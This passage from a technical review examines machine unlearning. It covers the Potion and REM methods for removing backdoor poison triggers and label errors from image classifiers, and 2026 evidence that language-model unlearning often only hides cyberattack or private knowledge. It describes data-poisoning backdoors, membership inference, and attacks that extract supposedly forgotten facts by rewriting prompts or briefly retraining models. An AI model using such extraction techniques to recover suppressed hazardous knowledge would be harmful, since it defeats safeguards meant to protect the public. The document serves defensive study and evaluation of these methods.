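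The threshold needed a new rule as well. ASSD sets it from the size of the forget set, which is little help when the owner doesn't know how much poison there is. Potion starts with a threshold so strict that it changes very few weights and then loosens it step by step. After each step it measures how many of the known poisoned images still get the attacker's label, and it stops when this accuracy has fallen to 20% of its starting value. (The printed formula starts from 25 times the known share of poison, which would change more weights than ASSD does. The surrounding explanation makes sense only if the share is divided by 25.)

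The search stops at 20% because about a tenth of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images actually belong to class zero. A repaired model should still classify them that way, and would reach 0% only if it were damaged enough to get them wrong. Goel and colleagues had chosen SSD's settings partly by how many of the known poisoned images changed class, which Schoepf and colleagues suspect caused some of SSD's worst losses.

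They tested Potion on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images. The table gives averages over all discovery rates from 10% to 100% and, separately, the results when only one poisoned image is known. "Healed" is the model's accuracy on images with the trigger, as a percentage of the accuracy it would have on them if retrained without any poison.

| Method | Healed, 10–100% known | Change in accuracy, points | Healed, one image known | Change in accuracy, points |
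|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 18.24 | 0.00 | 18.24 | 0.00 |
| Retraining | 40.68 | +0.04 | 19.49 | +0.11 |
| SSD | 83.41 | −5.68 | 18.24 | 0.00 |
| SSD with Potion's search | 87.52 | −3.76 | 18.24 | 0.00 |
| LFSSD with Potion's search | 92.49 | −2.62 | 60.60 | −5.94 |
| Potion | 93.72 | −1.41 | 68.01 | −1.34 |

Most of the improvement in healing comes from the search and from replacing SSD's importance measure with LFSSD's. Dropping the square adds only about one point of healing but nearly halves the loss of accuracy. The result from a single image depends on the step size of the search. Potion healed 50% with smaller steps and 81% with larger ones, apparently because a search that overshoots removes more of the trigger.

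Other triggers were harder to unlearn. On a Vision Transformer and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Potion healed 97% of the damage from the white patch but 81% when the trigger was a faint wave across the whole picture. With one wave image known, healing rose from 14% before unlearning to only 24%. When the patch appeared in a random corner of each picture, Potion again healed about 98% if at least a tenth of the poison was known, but knowing a single image had no effect. On the full 1,000-class ImageNet, it healed 71% of the damage from the ordinary patch.

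Schoepf and colleagues left out unaltered pictures with wrong labels. They argued that these examples share nothing that a method could remove, so finding some of them does not help with the rest.

### Errors with nothing in common

The REM study includes those errors. Schoepf and colleagues sort tasks by discovery rate and by regularity, meaning how much the corrupted examples have in common. Regularity is low for random wrong labels, medium for labels swapped between two classes, and high for a shared trigger. One way to measure it is to train models without a given corrupted example and see how often they still predict its corrupted label. They will do so for an image with a trigger, because they can learn the trigger from other images, but rarely for a cat randomly labelled "chair".

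Regularity also explains why retraining fails so suddenly on triggers. A few undiscovered poisoned images affect every image with the patch. An undiscovered random error mostly affects one image, so retraining with some of these errors left in the dataset does limited harm.

Potion has the opposite pattern. It works on triggers but fails on random label errors, where it removes much of the model's general accuracy. The stopping rule probably makes this worse. If the known errors depend on different weights, the model's accuracy on them falls slowly as the threshold loosens, and the search continues until it has changed a large part of the network.

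This fits poorly with the idea behind SSD, that a few parameters matter a great deal to a few examples. Random label errors are the clearest case of memorisation, so a method built on that idea should do well on them. Each error may still depend on only a few weights, but if those weights differ for every picture, a thousand errors together could depend on much of the network. The evidence so far suggests that unwanted data is concentrated in few parameters when its examples share a pattern, and an owner who doesn't know what kind of corruption is present can't assume that they do.

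### REM: moving the corruption and discarding it

Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM) doesn't need the corruption to be concentrated in one part of the model beforehand. It borrows from Example-Tied Dropout, a training method in which each example uses a shared set of neurons and a few of its own. Dropping the individual neurons after training removes many random errors, but a trigger survives because it is stored in the shared neurons. REM takes a model that has already finished ordinary training and works in four steps.

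First it expands the network with new neurons that have random weights. Next it removes the known corrupted examples from the original part, using only the forget set. For this it uses Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), a method from language-model unlearning. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the corrupted label and $p_0$ is the same probability before unlearning, NPO minimises

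$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{p}{p_0}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

averaged over the forget set, with $\beta=1$ in these experiments. The pressure on the weights fades as $p$ approaches zero. Simple gradient ascent, which just increases the loss on the forget set, has no such brake and can wreck the model. (The REM paper puts the cross-entropy loss in the place of the probability. Since that loss falls when the probability rises, the printed signs would teach the model the wrong labels and must be a slip.)

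The removal harms the model's general accuracy, so in the third step REM trains the expanded network on all the training data, including the corrupted examples. Each example passes through the whole original part and a fifth of the new neurons. The known corrupted examples all share the same fifth, which becomes a channel for the corruption, while every other example gets a random fifth. Meanwhile, REM keeps applying NPO to the original part so that the corruption is easier to learn in the new neurons than in the old ones. Undiscovered corrupted examples use random fifths that overlap only partly with the channel. REM repeats the second and third steps for up to ten passes over the data, then drops the new neurons.

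In a test where half of the poisoned images were known, the original part of the model at first gave 99% of the poisoned images the attacker's label. After five passes, this fell to about 10%, the rate expected by chance with ten classes.

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 with 1,000 corrupted images and a ResNet-9 at half its usual capacity. An appendix adds results for the full-size network. The results here are averages over the three kinds of corruption and ten discovery rates. "Healed" is the percentage of corrupted training images that the model labels correctly, and "utility" is the model's accuracy on clean test images.

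| Method | Half size: healed | Half size: utility | Full size: healed | Full size: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.33 | 89.94 | 15.24 | 90.87 |
| Retraining | 53.61 | 90.46 | 44.13 | 91.46 |
| Potion | 49.39 | 53.06 | 46.79 | 55.78 |
| NPO alone | 64.84 | 87.59 | 54.54 | 87.66 |
| REM | 81.16 | 90.54 | 65.35 | 91.33 |

REM is clearly the best of these methods at either size, but it heals much less in the full-size network, which has more room to memorise errors. Potion had good results on triggers despite its low average. It did far better in an additional CIFAR-10 experiment with smaller selections of neurons, healing 78.5% and keeping 85.8% utility, second only to REM. Potion doesn't use these selections, so the difference presumably comes from how the researchers trained the starting models.

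When Schoepf and colleagues replaced redirection with ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set and kept the rest of REM, the half-size network still healed 77.3%, about four points less than with redirection. They call redirection essential, but that difference is not large next to standard errors of around two points on each figure. Much of REM's lead over NPO alone seems to come from alternating removal with repair.

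On a Vision Transformer trained to read house numbers, REM healed 84.7% with 86.5% utility, while gradient ascent healed 80.3% with 83.4% utility. Gradient ascent was much faster in the CIFAR-10 tests, taking 0.2% of the original training time compared with 10.7% for REM.

The researchers see neuron selection as REM's main weakness. An idealised version that is given every corrupted example, and can send them all through the same channel, performs better than the real one. Each new neuron is currently either on or off for a given example. They suggest softer selections, which might let undiscovered examples move towards the channel. Any weakness of the removal method in REM's second step also affects REM. REM needs the full training set, so it doesn't suit the model owners for whom Foster and colleagues designed JiT. The experiments cover only image classifiers. Schoepf and colleagues expect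 REM to work on larger models because other researchers have used a method like Example-Tied Dropout in language models, but that work prevented memorisation during training and removed nothing afterwards.

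## Can unlearning remove private or hazardous knowledge? The evidence to 2026

A wrong delivery label, or a white patch in the corner of a picture, does harm only through the model's answers. Once those are right again, it hardly matters whether traces of the bad data remain in the weights. Traces of private or hazardous information matter more, because someone may try to extract them. Tests therefore need to show what a determined person could still get out of the model, and Schoepf's methods have had much less testing of this kind.

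### What Schoepf has claimed for unlearning

Foster and colleagues begin the SSD paper by writing that unlearning is becoming important for complying with privacy law and for removing "harmful, manipulated, or outdated information". "Harmful" could cover instructions for a cyberattack, but they tested SSD only on image classifiers. The papers on ASSD, Potion and REM deal with errors and poisoned data in delivery records and images. Schoepf also gives a scientific reason for the work, saying that unlearning can help researchers understand how and where models store information.

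ML Anthology lists two workshop papers from 2024 that come closer to AI safety. Schoepf and Foster wrote *Learning to Forget Using Hypernetworks* with Jose Miguel Lara Rangel, Usman Anwar and David Krueger. A hypernetwork generates the parameters of another network. *Attack Atlas*, which Schoepf wrote with twelve others, covers the difficulties of red teaming generative AI. Schoepf does not seem to have commented publicly on the risks of advanced AI in papers, talks or interviews. Other researchers came up with the idea of using unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge from language models.

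### Does SSD protect privacy?

Foster and colleagues argue that the knowledge SSD leaves in a model is general and violates nobody's privacy. If a parameter matters as much to the rest of the training data as to the forget set, it probably encodes something common to many examples, such as the shape of a person. They see "little to no threat to differential privacy or the right to be forgotten" in such parameters. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much a model's behaviour can depend on any one person's data.

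This is plausible for a single parameter, but a network uses many of them together. Forty weights could each be useful for faces in general and still identify Jane Smith in combination. SSD would leave all forty unchanged, because none of them meets its criterion for dampening. The Vision Transformer still recognised more than half of the electrical devices after SSD, which shows that quite specific knowledge can survive. SSD also lacks the kind of bound that differential privacy requires, so comparing the two overstates the protection SSD can provide.

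Foster and colleagues rely on the membership inference attack instead of a proof, but it had missed two-thirds of the face photographs even before unlearning. Its score is also an average over the forget set, which can hide the people most at risk. The blogger martinyeung (2026), in *修正機器遺忘中的隱私與效能測量*, summarises a 2025 USENIX Security paper by N. Naderloui and co-workers on this problem. Most training examples are fairly safe from such attacks, but the unusual ones, which models memorise more strongly, are not. Naderloui's group therefore built an attack that judges each example separately and aimed it at the vulnerable ones. Against one unlearning method based on gradient ascent, it identified over 20% of the forgotten examples while wrongly flagging only 1% of examples the model had never trained on. For short passages of text in a language model, it identified up to 54%. martinyeung does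 not name SSD among the methods, but the objection to averages applies to its published scores too.

Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested SSD in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025). They define success through a game in which an adversary tries to tell an unlearned model from one retrained without the forget set. The adversary knows the original model, the training and unlearning procedures, all the training data and the forget set. A method passes if no efficient adversary can do noticeably better than guessing. The researchers wrote two such tests, one using membership inference scores and the other using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between outputs, and applied them to ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10. SSD, Bad Teacher, Amnesiac and a fourth method with a mathematical certificate all failed.

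SSD could not pass even in principle when the adversary can see the parameters, because its formula gives the same result each time. An adversary who has the original model can run SSD on it and check whether the resulting parameters match those of the model being tested. Brimhall and colleagues conclude that a deterministic method can satisfy their definition only if it produces exactly the same model as retraining, which is impossible when the outcome of retraining varies.

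Brimhall and colleagues set a very strict standard, though. Someone who only uses a face classifier online has neither the original model nor its training data, and could recognise that a model has been through SSD without being able to recover a photograph. They also show that methods using differential privacy can meet a version of the definition in which the adversary sees only outputs, but the model then becomes no more useful than one with random weights. Earlier work they cite raises a more practical worry, because attackers who had both the original and the unlearned model recovered forgotten data from the differences between them. An owner who has already released the original can't rule out such an attack.

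Foster and colleagues' results also depend on which trained model they happened to start from. The group that found the batching error in SSD's code examined this in a separate text, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning Using Only a Single Training Seed*. Researchers usually train one model and then run each unlearning method on it several times. Let $Z$ be a score after unlearning, such as accuracy on the forget set, and $S$ the random seed used in training. The full variance of the score is

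$$\mathrm{var}(Z)=\mathrm{var}\big(E[Z\mid S]\big)+E\big[\mathrm{var}(Z\mid S)\big].$$

Repeating the unlearning on one model measures only the second term, the variation between unlearning runs. SSD is deterministic, so this term is zero and the method looks perfectly stable even if its results vary widely from one trained model to the next.

Lanyon and colleagues trained ResNet18 with eleven different seeds and ran the unlearning methods on each model. Accuracy on both retained and forgotten data varied disproportionately for SSD and LFSSD. The effect evidently differs between cases, since results for one removed class in the group's other experiment hardly varied until they corrected the code. A company that has to delete someone's data has one model, and it can't predict from good average results on other models what SSD will do to its own. To find out, it would have to compare the result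 with a retrained model, which requires the retraining it was trying to avoid.

### Unlearning and the EU's AI Act

Privacy law may not be the best reason for unlearning. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, note that legal and technical scholars have questioned whether the right to be forgotten calls for unlearning and whether unlearning could ever fully satisfy it. They look instead at the European Union's AI Act and find six possible uses for unlearning: improving accuracy, reducing bias, countering attacks that extract confidential data, countering data poisoning, reducing other risks from generated content, and helping with copyright.

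The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate enough for their purpose. Removing mislabelled data could help, and this is close to what Schoepf built ASSD for. Marino and colleagues note that this use needs no privacy guarantee, because the provider can measure whether accuracy has improved. The main obstacle is finding the wrong labels, and studies disagree on whether finding only some of them is enough. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to guard against attacks including data poisoning, and Potion and REM could be used for this.

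The gaps are wider for large generative models, where the target is often a fact or concept that doesn't correspond to any identifiable set of training examples. SSD needs such a set to start. Removing one person's data can also expose someone else's, because examples that were fairly safe may become the unusual ones. Outsiders could send false deletion requests to harm a model. Marino and colleagues think unlearning cannot remedy a breach of the Act's rules on the training data itself, although they would like lawmakers or courts to settle the point. They still want researchers to pursue unlearning for these purposes, and their objections are to the state of the whole field, not to SSD in particular.

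### Hazardous knowledge in language models

The Act also obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce "systemic" risks. An early draft of its code of practice included help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among these risks. Developers currently deal with them mainly by training models to refuse and by filtering their inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that the knowledge stays in the model, so a determined attacker may get past these defences and extract it, which would be impossible if the model lacked the knowledge.

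It is doubtful that unlearning achieves this. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They then tried six methods for making it forget some of them. SSD was not among the six. Two methods work through the prompt without changing the weights, and these did badly even on ordinary tests. The other four train the model further. One of these is NPO, which REM uses for its removal step.

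The researchers then attacked the four trained models with another language model, which rewrote questions about two forgotten authors until it got an answer or stopped. In the table, "forget quality" is an ordinary test of how closely the model resembles one that never saw the forgotten authors (1 is best). "Recovery" is the percentage of attempts that a separate model judged to have leaked part of the right answer.

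| Method | Forget quality | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5 |

SimNPO has an almost perfect score on the ordinary test, yet three-quarters of the attempts succeeded against it. Microsoft presented the results in November 2026 under the title *Forgotten, or just hidden?*

The recovery figures are probably somewhat too high. When a person checked ten of the answers, the automatic judge had scored seven correctly. Two of its three mistakes were plausible but false answers that it had counted as leaks. Some correct answers may also have been guesses. The paper's main example is the birthplace of the writer Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which is Kuwait City, and the name suggests the answer. Testing a model that had never trained on the two authors would show how often guesses are correct,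 but Gupta and colleagues compare their results only with the model before unlearning. Guesses seem unlikely to explain most of a rate above 70%. When the researchers just translated the questions into seven other languages, only 2.95% of the answers counted as leaks, though by a different measure that looks for shared words.

Facts about invented authors are harmless, and the model had only recently learned them. Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied real hazardous knowledge, using publicly available models that others had trained to forget material related to cyberattacks. They conclude that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the details. The usual test has 1,987 multiple-choice questions,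 which the model answers with a letter. Some of the unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first for most of the questions that the model could answer before unlearning.

The researchers found that the knowledge was hidden in two ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity sets off a disturbance that spoils the rest of the computation. These models did best on the usual test, but they have learned something much like the poison triggers that Potion is meant to remove. In others, the answer seems to form in the middle layers, and the last layers then suppress it. NPO works this way. In several models, undoing the change in a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons made some of the suppressed answers rank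 first again. The site names six of the methods, and SSD is not among them.

The finding about NPO raises the question of whether the original part of a network repaired with REM still holds the corruption in a suppressed form. Schoepf and colleagues judged REM by the labels the repaired network gives, which is the right test for corrupted pictures but can't detect suppressed corruption. This limitation hardly matters for a poison trigger, but it would matter a great deal if someone used REM to remove private or dangerous information.

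### Objections to the recovery tests

Feng, Xu and colleagues question whether recovered answers prove the knowledge was there all along. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), they argue that some tests give the model a good deal of new information, through the prompt or further training, and then count it as recovered. They want testers to add as little information as possible and to consider a wider range of uses, including open-ended writing, since a model can do well on multiple-choice questions and badly elsewhere.

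凤凰网 reports that in 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger trained unlearned models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts, then tested them on others that nobody could work out from the first group. Accuracy on these returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The models can't have learned the other facts from this training, so they must still have held them.

The post *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes a similar check with a less clear result. Further training on unrelated material raised hazardous-knowledge scores for models from five of six unlearning methods, though one of those models had also improved in general ability. When the researchers read the recovered answers, only 40–47% seemed genuine, and the rest were self-contradictory or nonsensical. Multiple-choice scores can therefore overstate how much usable knowledge comes back. The same caution applies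 to the 14 models in Anthropic's study, because ranking the right answer first is easier than explaining how an attack works.

*Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* argues that recovery is often easy because most unlearning methods barely change the weights. The structure behind an ability stays in place, and a little further training reconnects it. The paper's remedy is distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the outputs of the unlearned one and so never acquires the hidden structure. This requires much of the computation that retraining would. SSD also changes very few weights, but it picks the ones most specific to the forget set. Foster and colleagues did not try to recover the forgotten data, so whether this makes recovery harder is an open question.

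A defender of these methods can argue that hiding knowledge is still useful if it makes misuse harder, and 凤凰网 grants that blocking dangerous answers has value. How useful it is depends on what the attacker can do. In Gupta and colleagues' study, where the attacker could only ask questions, the best method reduced the number of successful attempts by about a sixth. This gain is modest, but a company running its own model can also use filters and watch for repeated attempts. Suppression gives much less protection once people can download the weights and retrain the model. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) finds no standard test that reliably separates suppression from real forgetting, and none in which an attacker has the weights and adapts to the method. Developers therefore have no good way to measure how much harder they have made misuse.

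### Keeping the knowledge out during training

The more promising results come from work done before or during training. Anthropic has filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data so the model never learns it. The drawback is that each filtered dataset produces a model with one fixed set of abilities, so a developer who also wanted a version with full knowledge of virology for a vetted laboratory would have to train a second model.

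Anthropic, working with the company AE Studio, has tried to get the same effect from a single training run. The method, GRAM, adds neurons to every layer of a language model and divides them into modules, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a text about virology, it can use everything it has learned to predict the next word, but the text changes only the virology module. The developer can later delete the module or keep it for trusted users. REM also collects unwanted material in added neurons and then removes them, but it has to move the material there after the model has stored it elsewhere.

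The researchers tested GRAM on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on that subject, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore. In the same tests, an unlearning method applied after training only suppressed the knowledge, and a little further training restored it. Anthropic calls the work preliminary and has not used GRAM in its products. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with a real attack. Neither GRAM nor filtering helps the owner of an existing model, which is the case SSD was designed for. A model that can search the web may also be able to look up what it never learned.

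Anthropic also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. 凤凰网 describes an example from a companion study of neurons. One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the output towards the word "John", both for questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. Facts were also spread across many neurons, and for 15 of 18 test facts the researchers had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons to delete the fact. This casts doubt on the conjecture behind SSD. The weights of the "John" neuron matter to plenty of harmless text, so SSD would probably leave them unchanged. With a threshold low enough to select them, it would also damage the answer about the Gospel.
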